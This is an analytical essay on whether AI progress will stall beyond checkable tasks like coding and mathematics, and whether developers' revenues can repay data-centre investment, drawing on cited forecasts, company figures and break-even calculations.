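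In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus describes another experiment in which a hybrid system used nearly 100 times less energy than its rival. He notes that the hybrid's designers built it for a particular purpose, and he calls the neurosymbolic approach a starting point, "not a panacea".

In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus claims that the industry has already adopted his remedy, neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. His example is Claude Code, the Anthropic product through which many programmers use Claude as an agent. It runs the model inside an ordinary program, and Marcus says the core of that program is largely one big set of if-then rules, with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting. He concludes that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic and "isn't better because of scaling".

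The timing counts against this conclusion. Claude Code was already available in March 2025, when Ruthenis listed it among the products that had largely met his low expectations. Programmers changed their minds late that year, after Anthropic put a new model, Opus 4.5, inside it. The surrounding program had also improved by then, so both probably contributed. Running the old model in the new program, and the new model in the old program, would show how much each contributed.

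### An architecture that may not reach the goal

Bader makes the most general of these arguments. He told Milmo that if AGI requires a fundamentally different approach, developers are improving an architecture that can't reach it at any size. This explains why rising scores don't impress sceptics. Bader compares the effort to building ladders to reach the moon. Each taller ladder would bring the builders closer, so a chart of ladder heights would show progress even though no ladder could reach the moon.

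But he shows only what would follow if the architecture has a limit. Someone else has to show that the limit exists. Without that evidence, the same argument would apply to any technology that has not yet reached its goal.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed one such limit. He says current approaches train large feedforward circuits, in which information passes through a fixed series of steps without looping back. He argues that such circuits must be enormous to represent some concepts even approximately, and that they still have gaps. He gives the example of supposedly superhuman Go programs, which ordinary human players can easily beat. The objection applies less clearly to models that reason at length, because each token a model writes becomes input to its next step, which gives the system a loop.

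Sceptics often cite a survey from a report that Russell helped to organise. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked AI researchers whether scaling up current approaches was likely to produce AGI. Of the 475 who took part, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely", according to Live Science's 2025 article *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*.

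The survey is good evidence that many researchers doubted scaling at the time. But it asked about reaching AGI, so it is not a forecast of a stall. A researcher who expected models to improve quickly for ten years and then fall slightly short of AGI could have answered "very unlikely". Respondents also saw promise in reasoning models and better engineering, so many evidently expected progress to continue by other means. Some did go further and said that benchmark scores were levelling off and that OpenAI's rumoured GPT-5 had failed to appear. OpenAI released GPT-5 later in 2025, and Wiblin describes it as exactly on the existing trend, although the public thought it was a flop.

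The answers also predate the coding agents of late 2025, and the same researchers might answer differently now.

### Coding agents as a test

In October 2025, Karpathy dismissed AI agents and said it would take another decade to make them work. Useful coding agents arrived within two months, apparently without progress on continual learning, world models or the other supposed requirements.

This counts heavily against the claim that useful agents require those things. Ruthenis had written that software agents break down once a codebase becomes complex enough, and he expected the evidence to rule out more optimistic views by the end of 2025, but it went against his view. The evidence doesn't refute the weaker claim, because an agent can write good software without being able to learn a new profession.

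The sceptics reply that programming is a special case. Its results are easy to check automatically, and Wiblin says that getting coding agents to work through reinforcement learning was the companies' top priority. Marcus deserves some credit for making this point before the agents arrived. In February 2025 he wrote that longer reasoning would help in mathematics and coding, where developers can generate huge amounts of verified data, but was unlikely to work well on open-ended problems. LeCun gave Gamble a similar explanation in 2026, saying that reasoning in these two fields is more or less the manipulation of symbols. The agents had already succeeded by then, so his explanation is weaker evidence for his theory.

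Mistakes in programming are also unusually easy to undo. An agent that can't predict what a change will do can make the change, run the tests and revert it if they fail. A surgeon or a chemical plant operator can't work this way. LeCun could therefore be right that language models predict consequences badly, even if they code well. If he is right, the models should struggle most where results are slow to appear or actions are hard to reverse.

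A weakness in the sceptics' reply is that a lot of work may be checkable. The mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November 2026. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) credited Alpöge's guidance and specialised proof-checking software, and compared the result to a chess computer's victory that led to little else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argued instead that the methods should extend to anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

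If Yudkowsky is right, current methods might find the discovery that sceptics say is missing. Patel considers this very implausible. He doubts that an automated researcher that lacks learning abilities children have could solve a problem people have failed to solve for decades. But a system can help people build an ability into another system without having that ability itself, just as a calculator can help an engineer design a better computer. METR's finding that AI has probably sped up progress at Anthropic makes the possibility harder to dismiss than it was when Patel wrote.

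Ruthenis had made an exception for mathematics. He expected that longer reasoning would not enable models to solve it, and said that if they did, the rest of his predictions might be invalid. One famous proof is a good reason for him to reconsider, though it doesn't amount to solving mathematics.

### When does a change count as a new discovery?

Both sides can cite reasoning models in their favour. Marcus, for instance, says companies needed a new thing to scale because the old one had stopped giving large returns. The two sides agree on what happened but disagree about what counts as new.

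| A change is a new discovery if... | Reasoning models, 2024 | Coding agents, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| more compute for the existing methods would not have produced it | Yes | Probably not |
| it joins a neural network to symbolic rules | Partly, since programs mark the answers in training | Yes |
| it supplies something on the sceptics' lists, such as learning on the job | No | No |

The first test best fits the distinction between developing new methods and scaling up existing ones. By that test, people who said in early 2024 that larger pretraining runs would not be enough were right. Spending ten times as much on pretraining would not have produced a reasoning model, even though the ingredients were not new. Researchers had used reinforcement learning for decades and had known for about two years that models do better when they write out their steps. People who said in October 2025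 that useful agents needed another breakthrough were wrong, because developers built those agents largely by extending methods they already had.

Marcus does better under the second test, but his claim then matters less to investors. If a conventional program wrapped around a language model is a new discovery, software companies make new discoveries routinely, so it would be true that further gains need them, but this would hardly worry an investor. Under the third test, the sceptics were wrong about what useful agents required, and their doubts about AGI are unresolved.

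The same dispute is likely to return over continual learning. Patel predicted that a laboratory would release something under that name in 2026, that it would count as progress, and that human-level learning on the job might still take another five to ten years. Each side could claim every step of such gradual progress as support for its view, so it would help to agree on the test beforehand. A company that collects records of its model's work and retrains the model on them every month is refining current methods. By the first and third tests, it would be a new discovery if a model in use acquired a lasting skill from a few corrections by one user, without its developer building any training for that skill. Safe Superintelligence's product could be an early case, depending on whether it learns new skills or only remembers more about its users.

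## The case that existing models are enough, and whether they could repay the spending

People who think existing models are enough expect companies to spend years changing how they work even if development stopped tomorrow.

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, has made this argument for years. At the end of 2025 he told Knowledge at Wharton that AI development could stop that day and still leave "10 years of disruption" while people worked out what to do with it, though he doesn't expect it to stop. NAB Amplify quoted him giving the same figure in an earlier discussion of four possible futures, where he called static AI the least likely. The models have improved a great deal between the two estimates. An unchanged figure makes sense if each new model adds unused potential faster than businesses can use up the old, but it also suggests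 that ten years is a round number rather than a measurement.

Benedict Evans reaches a similar conclusion in *AI eats the world* (2026), a set of slides from May, by looking at markets that technology companies already serve, such as advertising, search and software. In advertising, he writes, Amazon, Google and Meta can see who buys which products, but their systems can't determine what the products are or why anyone wants them. A language model can identify the coat in a photograph, find 20 others and explain how to choose between them. Better recommendations would sell more goods and more advertising, and today's models can probably do much of this already.

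Evans also thinks the spending is less outlandish than it sounds. His slides compare the four largest companies' planned investment for 2026 with the oil and gas industry's, which is higher, at about $1 trillion a year. The comparison shows that the world can finance investment on this scale, but not that the investment will pay off, since oil companies already have customers for their oil.

### Why organisations take years to change

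The usual precedent is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David compared in 1990 with the spread of computers. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to each machine. Many owners first replaced the engine with one large electric motor and left everything else in place, and they gained little. The big gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines on a single floor in the order of the work, and stop one without stopping the rest. Electric motors drove less than 5% of American factory machinery in 1899, nearly two decades after the first power stations opened, and they took about two more decades to reach half.

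A company that gives its staff a chatbot to write the same reports faster is like a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old drive shaft. Supermarkets went further after adopting barcodes in the 1970s, according to Evans's slides. Automated stock control let them carry about five times as many products, a range nobody could have managed by hand. This was a larger gain than counting the old range faster would have been.

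Mollick thinks managers often prevent this kind of change by how they measure it. In comments Fortune (2026) published in May, he argued that demanding a 10% improvement limits people to small improvements to existing processes. Another obstacle is that much of what a company knows isn't written down. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* discusses this tacit knowledge along with trade secrets, privacy and regulation, all of which keep useful information away from the models. Someone has to find out how each workplace does things before an AI system can do them there.

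Diane Coyle, an economist at the University of Cambridge, says that past revolutionary technologies usually took about 10 to 50 years to affect productivity (Eisenhammer, 2026, *AI’s race to transform the world before the money runs out*). In August 2026 the bank JP Morgan still found broad productivity gains from AI in the United States "elusive". That finding is consistent with slow adoption, but also with the models not being very useful.

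The electrification precedent doesn't show what happens when a technology stops improving, because motors and power supplies kept getting better and cheaper throughout those decades. It also gives investors little reassurance. A power station could earn money for decades while factories reorganised, but an AI chip may be nearly worthless after five years.

### Slow customers or inadequate models?

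Dean Ball, a policy writer who advised the White House on AI in 2025, replied to this view in July 2026. He said people had been calling the models good enough since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and had been wrong.

Anthropic's revenue growth supports him. According to Nolan, the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about twelve times that of a year earlier. The new coding agents came out during that year. If Anthropic had stopped at its September 2025 models, most of that growth would probably not have happened, however well its customers had reorganised.

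The speed of the change also counts against the idea that organisations are the main obstacle. By Wiblin's account, tens of thousands of programmers took up the new agents within weeks once the agents worked well enough. Adoption elsewhere may look slow partly because the products don't yet work well enough, and Evans himself suspects something similar. OpenAI speaks of a "capability gap" between what models can do and what people do with them. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Evans says OpenAI seems to use this phrase to avoid admitting that it lacks a product with a clear market. According to his slides, at least 80% of ChatGPT's users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day.

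Adoption is unusually easy in programming, though, because programmers like new tools and often don't need permission to change how they work. A hospital has neither advantage, so a model good enough for a hospital could still take ten years to spread through one.

Mollick and Ball can both be right, because "enough" has two meanings. Mollick means that existing models could keep businesses busy for years, while Ball is replying to people who think customers won't need anything better. The record since GPT-4 is strong evidence against the view Ball rejects, but little evidence against Mollick's. Even if existing models have many possible uses, investors who want to rely on Mollick's claim need customers to pay for those uses soon, and to pay the companies they have invested in.

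### Who keeps the value

Customers can gain a great deal from a technology while its suppliers earn very little. Eisenhammer notes that the railway collapse of 1873 ruined investors but the trains kept running. Evans expects something similar for language models. He compares them to mobile networks, a trillion-dollar industry that carries vastly more data than it did in 2010, though other companies built the applications and kept most of the value. He thinks model developers can charge high prices today because they can't meet demand, but are unlikely to keep that pricing power in the long run.

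So Evans's optimism about AI gives little support to the companies that make the models. Much of the value he expects in advertising would go to Google and Meta, which already sell it. DeLong's *Rashomon-AI* quotes the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who considers those two companies' advertising the most compelling consumer use of AI. Thompson says that most people don't want to pay for AI directly, and he sees a better market in businesses, which do pay for software.

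Some of the return for Google and Meta may never appear as new revenue. If AI threatens to take customers away from search, a company that spends $100 billion to keep them may have spent well even if its sales stay flat. Estimates of how much new revenue the industry needs leave out the value of keeping existing customers.

A stall would push down developers' prices. A developer with the best model can charge more than its rivals, and by the time they match it, it has released a better one. If the best models stopped improving, rivals would catch up and customers could choose on price. Some rivals release open-weight models, publishing the parameters so that anyone with enough chips can run them. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December the best of these, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind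 the best closed models available to the public, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, about six. The gap may be wider on tasks that benchmarks cover badly, and Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity in October. Catching up could also take longer than these figures suggest if open-weight developers rely on copying leading models that keep improving. But even a one-year lag would be short compared with leases that run for a decade or more.

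Prices could fall a long way. Wiblin reports that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models rose from 38% to over 70% in the year to May 2026, although people dispute which costs belong in the calculation. At a 70% margin, a dollar of sales costs 30 cents to supply. If competition cut the margin to 20%, the same service would sell for 37.5 cents, and customers would have to buy more than two and a half times as much to keep revenue level.

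Lower prices have so far slowed Anthropic's revenue growth only a little. According to Nolan, the company said that price cuts and discounts reduced its growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, but revenue still rose by more than $5 billion. Developers were improving their models quickly throughout this period, however, so these figures are weak evidence of what would happen to prices if progress stalled.

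Those who think existing models are enough can reasonably reply that, if progress stalled, developers could stop paying for research and training, which are among their largest costs, and live on the profit from the models they have. But that profit depends on having better models than competitors. A developer that stopped training alone would lose its lead within months, and if all developers stopped, none would have a lead to charge for. They could keep their margins only if customers stayed for other reasons, such as trust, convenience or the difficulty of switching.

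Owners of data centres are in a somewhat better position, since open-weight models have to run somewhere too. Cheap models could even increase demand for chips. But developers would no longer need the chips they now use for training, and would try to rent them out or give them up, which would push rents down.

### What the spending has to earn

David Cahn of Sequoia Capital made the best-known claim that current uses can't repay the investment. In an October 2025 post, *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*, he thought Microsoft and Amazon were mostly trying to sell what the models could already do, while Oracle, Meta and the data centre company CoreWeave were building on a scale that only AGI could explain. He was writing about proposals for 100 or even 250 gigawatts of data centres, which would cost about $4 trillion and $10 trillion respectively, based on the costs in Van Nieuwerburgh's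 *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026).

Part of Cahn's argument has not held up. He believed that progress had tapered off, but coding agents arrived soon afterwards. He put the yearly revenue rate at more than $12 billion for ChatGPT and more than $5 billion for Anthropic, and their combined rate is now about seven times as high, without AGI. Cahn's *AI in 2026* did forecast faster adoption by customers, along with delays for data centres and AGI. His claim about the largest proposals could still be true, because sevenfold growth from a small base doesn't pay for $10 trillion of equipment.

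Cahn also rejected the idea that companies can safely stockpile computing power and wait for demand. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said that at worst his company would have built a couple of years too early. But if chips lose a quarter of their value each year, a chip that sits unused for two years loses 44% of its value. *The biggest bet in history*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses the same rate to calculate that chips bought in 2025 will have lost about two-thirds of their value by 2029.

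Wear is also the basis for a simple rule from Wiblin. If the industry invests about $600 billion a year, he says, its data centres have to bring in about $600 billion of revenue every year, because the chips last only so long. The rule applies to an industry that keeps spending at this rate. If equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, the stock would settle at $2.4 trillion, since a quarter of that is the $600 billion replaced annually. Revenue of $600 billion would then cover only the replacements. A 15% return on the stock would take another $360 billion, not counting electricity or wages. Some of the money goes on buildings that last much longer than chips, which lowers the requirement, but the rule still seems to understate the revenue the industry needs.

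If the industry invested $600 billion once and then stopped, it would need to earn far less. In the first year, $240 billion would cover $150 billion of depreciation and a 15% return of $90 billion. The amount AI has to earn therefore depends on how long companies keep building, and a stall in progress would probably make them stop.

Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia Business School, expects up to about $9 trillion of AI investment in the United States from 2025 to 2032. He calculates that the American industry would need about $3.55 trillion of revenue a year by 2032 to earn 10%, according to Eisenhammer. The consulting firm Bain estimated that AI companies had to find more than $4.2 trillion of new revenue within five years. It concluded that productivity gains in existing markets would not be enough and that new markets would have to emerge, perhaps in robotics or new materials.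 Bain's conclusion contradicts the view that advertising, search and software will be enough, at least for the spending now planned.

### What the companies seem to believe

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, started from the other end. Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at Wharton, and Jonathan Wachter, of the investment firm Point72, asked how productive AI would have to become for the spending to make sense. They assumed that companies invest until the last dollar just breaks even. In their model, the amount of capital worth owning rises in proportion to productivity, so a sector that becomes *m* times as productive should own *m* times as much capital. The investment needed over four years is then

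I = K × (*m* − 1 + 0.25 + 3 × 0.25*m*)

- **I** is what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invest from 2024 to 2027, about $2,452 billion.
- **K** is the capital they had before the boom. They invested $155 billion in 2022, and if that only replaced the quarter of their equipment that wore out, they had $620 billion.
- ***m* − 1** is the expansion to the new level.
- **0.25** replaces the old equipment that wears out in the first year.
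- **3 × 0.25*m*** replaces a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years.

Solving for *m* gives (2,452/620 + 0.75)/1.75, or about 2.7, so the companies are behaving as if the AI sector's productivity has risen by that factor. In the model, the sector's yearly output grows from $870 billion to about $2.34 trillion once the new capital is in place, an increase of roughly $1.5 trillion.

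The result doesn't depend on the return investors demand. Wachter and Wachter use 15% elsewhere in the model, but this rate affects desired capital equally before and after the boom, so it cancels out. The result does depend on how fast equipment wears out. If equipment lasted six years instead of four, the same formula would give about 2.3. The result also relies on an estimate of $1,090 billion for 2027, a year for which no company had given formal guidance, and on treating all the 2022 investment as AI capital. If only part of that investment were counted, the starting stock would be smaller and the implied jump in productivity larger.

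This measures what managers must believe if they are acting sensibly, and isn't evidence that the jump has happened. Wachter and Wachter give two reasons why managers might not be acting sensibly. They may share a mistaken enthusiasm, as managers did when they laid too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. Or each may be spending to win a market that they can't all win, in which case total spending will be too high even if AI is as good as they think.

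The model also includes a path with no further jump after the first. The spending to 2027 still pays off on this path, provided the first jump was real, which gives some support to the view that a stall need not ruin the investment already made. But yearly investment then falls to about $441 billion by 2031, 60% below the 2027 estimate. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and the builders of data centres would lose much of their business even though their customers' spending had paid off.

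### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn

The two leading developers' results for late 2026 fall far short of these requirements and differ widely from each other. The figures for OpenAI come mostly from press reports, because it hasn't yet sold shares to the public.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter | $17 billion | About $10 billion |
| Growth on the second quarter | 47% | About 50% |
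| Operating loss, third quarter | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Yearly rate | $68 billion (third quarter times four) | $50 billion (end of November) |

Anthropic is close to covering its costs, so a business that sells existing models can come near to profit even while it pays to develop new ones. Its operating loss included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, and it blamed the rest mainly on computing power rented at short notice. Without those charges and share-based pay, its operating margin was 15%, down from 19% in the second quarter, Nolan reports. Over the first nine months of the year it lost $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion, and computing and infrastructure made up more than half of its expenses, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

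If revenue stayed at $68 billion a year, however, Anthropic could not meet its commitments from sales, even if it had no other expenses. After the first year, the commitments due before the end of 2030 average about $116 billion a year, on MarketWatch's figures. Anthropic had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and has since raised $81 billion by selling shares, so it could survive some years of weak revenue. It has also warned investors about its revenue: "we cannot assure you that it will continue to grow at all".

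OpenAI is in a harder position. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier and 20% below what it had hoped for. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) takes these figures from the Wall Street Journal, whose sources largely blamed the disappointing launch of GPT-6.2. OpenAI will use up about $45 billion of cash in 2026, 80% more than it expected at the start of the year, and expects to use another $40 billion in 2027, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). It has more than 100 million paying ChatGPT users, and its annualized advertising revenue has risen from $2 billion to $3 billion. But that is still only about 6% of its total revenue, so the market Evans considers so promising has done little for OpenAI so far.

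The pause in OpenAI's revenue growth is some evidence of what would happen if AI progress stalled. Revenue grew by about half in the quarter when the company launched GPT-6, which customers liked, and then stopped growing when its next model disappointed them. Existing models were not enough to keep revenue rising. However, the pause covers only two months at one company, and its competitors were improving at the time. Some customers may have left for a better model from Anthropic, which they couldn't have done if every developer had stalled. The episode is better evidence that a developer can stop growing when it falls behind its competitors than that total spending on AI would stop growing in a general stall.

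The two companies' combined revenue is about $118 billion a year, roughly a fifth of the $600 billion in Wiblin's rule. This leaves out what Google, Meta, Microsoft and others earn from AI in their own products, so the whole industry is closer to $600 billion. But Wiblin's July forecast that the pair would reach an annual rate of over $200 billion by the end of the year now looks too high. With OpenAI at $50 billion, Anthropic would need $150 billion, more than double its third-quarter rate.

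### When would one data centre break even?

An illustrative calculation shows how much a stall could matter. The construction costs come from Van Nieuwerburgh, and the other figures are assumptions.

- A 200-megawatt data centre costs $8.2 billion, of which $5.6 billion is for computing equipment and $2.6 billion for the building and power supply.
- The owner rents out the capacity for $2.8 billion in the first year and spends $0.3 billion a year on running it.
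- After five years the equipment is worthless, and the owner sells the building and power supply for $2 billion.
- Investors want a 10% yearly return, so a dollar that arrives in five years is worth about 62 cents today.

The three cases differ only in how rents change. Wiblin says the price of a given amount of computing power has fallen by about 30% a year over the past decade, and the example assumes that rents fall at this rate again in a stall. With slow improvement, demand grows enough to limit the fall to 15% a year. With continued improvement, demand keeps up with supply and rents stay level.

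| Illustrative case | Change in rent each year | Total rent over five years | Gain or loss in today's money | First-year rent needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | −30% | $7.8 billion | −$1.8 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Slow improvement | −15% | $10.4 billion | About zero | $2.8 billion |
| Continued improvement | None | $14.0 billion | +$2.5 billion | $2.1 billion |

The first-year rent is set so that the owner just breaks even if improvement is slow. The important result is that the owner needs about 70% more rent in the first year if a stall follows than if improvement continues.

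Someone who thinks existing models are enough should object to the first row. If progress stalled, rents might not fall by 30% a year, because new customers could keep arriving and companies would add fewer chips. If rents fell by only 15% a year, the data centre would break even without better models. But adoption would have to fill the data centres within about five years, and it would come too late if it spread at the pace of electrification.

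Recent rents have been better than in any of the three cases. Wiblin reported in July that the cost of renting an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, had risen by 50% since December, and that many AI chips were still in full use six to eight years after manufacture. If rents stayed level, three more years of use would earn the owner about $3.5 billion more in today's money. In a stall, the extra years would add almost nothing, because by the sixth year the rent would barely cover the running costs.

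A long lease shifts the loss from the owner to the developer renting the capacity. Suppose a developer such as Anthropic had agreed to pay $2.8 billion a year for all five years. The owner would collect $14 billion whether or not models kept improving. If progress stalled, the developer would pay $6.2 billion more than the capacity's market value. The owner would be protected only while the developer could pay, and the stall could make that harder by lowering the price of what the developer sells.

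## How far progress extends beyond tasks that can be checked automatically

AI's steepest gains have come in programming and mathematics, where software can often check whether an answer is right. Planned data centres will also need customers who do other kinds of work, such as running a business or deciding which research to pursue, where results come slowly and people dispute them. If the gains carry over to that work, benchmark trends are a fair guide to what customers will be able to buy. Otherwise, models could keep improving on popular benchmarks for years and still fall short of what customers in much of the economy expect.

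### Why checkable work improves fastest

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt. Suppose a model is learning to fix bugs, and each attempt takes ten minutes, including the tests. A developer who runs 1,000 copies gets 6,000 scored attempts an hour. Now suppose the model is learning to choose research projects, and nobody can tell for six months whether a choice was good. The same 1,000 copies would produce 2,000 scores a year, and each would require an expensive project. The scores would also be less reliable, since a sensible project can fail through bad luck.

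Developers have some ways to train models on tasks that can't be checked automatically. They can ask people to rate the work, which is slow and costly, or have another model rate it, which helps only if that model is a good judge. They can also train on checkable tasks and hope that the skills carry over. That is reasonable up to a point, because planning and noticing that an approach has failed are useful in almost any job. But it isn't clear that learning to pass software tests helps a model judge which of two business plans is better.

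Even in programming, automatic checks can miss part of the job. METR's *Research Update* (2025) evaluated Claude 3.7 Sonnet on real programming tasks, using tests written by the software's maintainers. The model's code passed 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points. Researchers also read a sample of the submissions and found none that a maintainer could have accepted without changes. Newer models write much better code, but training still rewards whatever the tests measure.

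Mathematics is similarly divided between formal proofs, which a computer can check line by line, and proofs in ordinary prose, which still need a careful reader. When OpenAI released a large set of AI-generated results on 6 October 2026, it included formal versions of many of the proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

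The forecast in *AI Takeoff*, by the pseudonymous writer ronbodkin (2026), depends on how quickly AI improves at judgments that are hard to check. It assumes that AI research needs two kinds of judgment. One is predicting whether a gain in a small experiment will survive at full scale, which researchers can find out fairly quickly. The other is knowing whether what they measured has any real value, which is much harder to check. If AI improves equally fast at both, the forecast has it surpassing top experts in June 2027. If it improves at the second only a sixth as fast, the date moves to February 2029. Both rates are assumptions, so the forecast is not evidence for either, but a 20-month delay would matter a great deal to a company whose chips last about five years.

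### Tests of judgment

METR tested judgment directly in its November 2026 update, in which Kinniment and colleagues reported that time horizons were still growing quickly. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the move to more creative tests and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. He said that a fuller understanding will take much more work.

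The first result is less damning than it seems, because an evaluation that METR's staff would find useful is a contribution to their specialised field, and most professional programmers would presumably fail to produce one too. The second result matters more for the future of current methods. Developers who want to train models on work that no program can check will often need other models to mark it, and a model that judges arguments worse than people do will sometimes reward the wrong ones.

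Both results also measure ability at only one time, so they don't show how fast judgment is improving. A sceptic who wants to prove that it has stalled needs a series of such tests. Such a series may be possible, since METR (2026) had already used a dataset of rated conceptual arguments in September, when it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before release.

Epoch AI's hand-graded test on its own staff's work covers more of an ordinary job. None of the six models that Kelly Hong tested met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the key findings.

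OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index. An investor who looked only at the index would have expected similar scores. The benchmarks behind the index evidently leave out something that matters to employers, and Anthropic seems to have developed more of it.

Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which is another reason to worry about using them as graders. This finding weakens one piece of evidence for current methods, Fable 5's near-total success on OpenAI's GDPval test in July 2026, because AI models graded the answers. Models have certainly improved at professional tasks, but graders that favor AI-written answers would overstate the improvement.

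Performance at running a business is even harder to grade, because a bad decision may not show up in the accounts for weeks. In 2025, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, put a Claude model in charge of a small shop at Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, let customers talk it into discounts and passed up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15 online. The shop did much better later that year with newer models, better tools and stricter procedures. Some of the improvement was due to the people who designed those procedures, and one shop in a friendly office is only anecdotal evidence. Still, the early mistakes were in pricing and bargaining, which a shopkeeper of modest ability can usually handle.

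### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) provides some of the best public evidence about real work, because it covers jobs that OpenAI's researchers chose to give to agents. OpenAI estimated how long each job would take a person and how often agents finished the jobs without help. On jobs of two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On jobs of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

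These are large gains in seven months, on work nobody designed as a test. But agents still fail more than half the time on jobs that take a person a morning.

Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs models for users. Whether work can be checked can't fully explain this gap, because engineers can test whether that code works and measure its speed. Code that has to fit into a large existing system may be hard for agents to write even when it is easy to test.

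In September, OpenAI reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention, and that people set the research priorities and judged which ideas to pursue, according to Fortune (2026). The report's success charts left out uncertain outcomes, according to The Rundown AI. If uncertain outcomes are more often failures than successes, leaving them out would have made the agents look better than they were. OpenAI used an updated method for the comparison in November.

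Researchers interviewed for the November report still criticized the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". They said the ideas the report sampled from GPT-6 Astra had come from people. But according to The Rundown AI, they also said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra. Sceptics had doubted that agents could make this kind of contribution. However, the report covers few such cases, and OpenAI has an interest in publicizing them.

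The same researchers valued the agents highly. Asked hypothetically, the median of 101 respondents would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep three months of access to the best agents. Agents that fail this often can still be very useful if their failures are easy to spot. Suppose a job takes a researcher three hours, an agent succeeds at it 46% of the time, and checking the result takes ten minutes. Each attempt then saves about an hour and a quarter on average. If checking took an hour and a half, the researcher would lose time by delegating.

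How easily a model's work can be checked affects its value to customers as well as its training. Even if models succeeded equally often in every profession, they would be worth more in those where people can quickly recognise a good result. A lawyer who has to reread every case an agent cites saves much less time than a programmer who can run the tests.

### Real work against the benchmark trend

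Ramez Naam makes the strongest published argument that benchmarks exaggerate what agents can do. He compared the task lengths from inside OpenAI and Google with three estimates of what models can do. Two convert scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR time horizons, using the close relationship between the two measures. The third comes from AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI research accelerates until it produces superintelligence.

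| Estimate of the 80% time horizon | Multiple of OpenAI's figure | Multiple of Google's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred from index scores, for the same models | 33 | 41 |
| AI 2027 scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Inferred from index scores, for the best models on 1 September 2026 | 133 | 177 |

Naam gives the estimate in the last row as 26.7 hours, which implies that the companies' own figures are about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. The first row is the fairest comparison because it compares the same models. The larger ratios are partly due to comparing the models in the companies' data with the best models that existed or that the scenario imagined.

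Naam thinks the gap comes from how benchmark tasks are selected. Researchers choose tasks that a computer can mark as a success or a failure, which are tidier than real work. The newsletter Understanding AI made the same point in April 2026, describing benchmark tasks as "well-defined, self-contained, and easily verified". Errors in the human completion times can't explain a gap this large. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, even a systematic error as big as the usual difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of only 2.3.

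However, the size of the gap between benchmark and reality depends heavily on the choice of an 80% success rate. OpenAI's 46% success on jobs of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of around two hours, roughly ten times its 80% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a ratio of only about five on METR's tasks. Repeating the comparison at 50% would therefore shrink the gap from a factor of 33 to about 15. This rough calculation suggests that agents at OpenAI do better on long jobs than their unreliability on short ones would lead one to expect.

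One possible reason is that some of the jobs were impossible, an objection critics have put to Naam. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault that is really in someone else's system, or leave out a password the agent needs. If a fifth of all jobs were like this, even the most capable agent could not reach 80% success at any length, so its 80% horizon would be zero. If 15% were impossible and the rest behaved like METR's tasks, the 80% horizon would be a fifth as long as it would otherwise be, which would account for much of the gap.

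Poor instructions or missing access would not entirely excuse an agent's failure, because real work includes badly specified jobs, and a good employee notices when a password is missing and asks for it. But a company could fix some of these failures by giving agents better instructions and access, without waiting for a better model.

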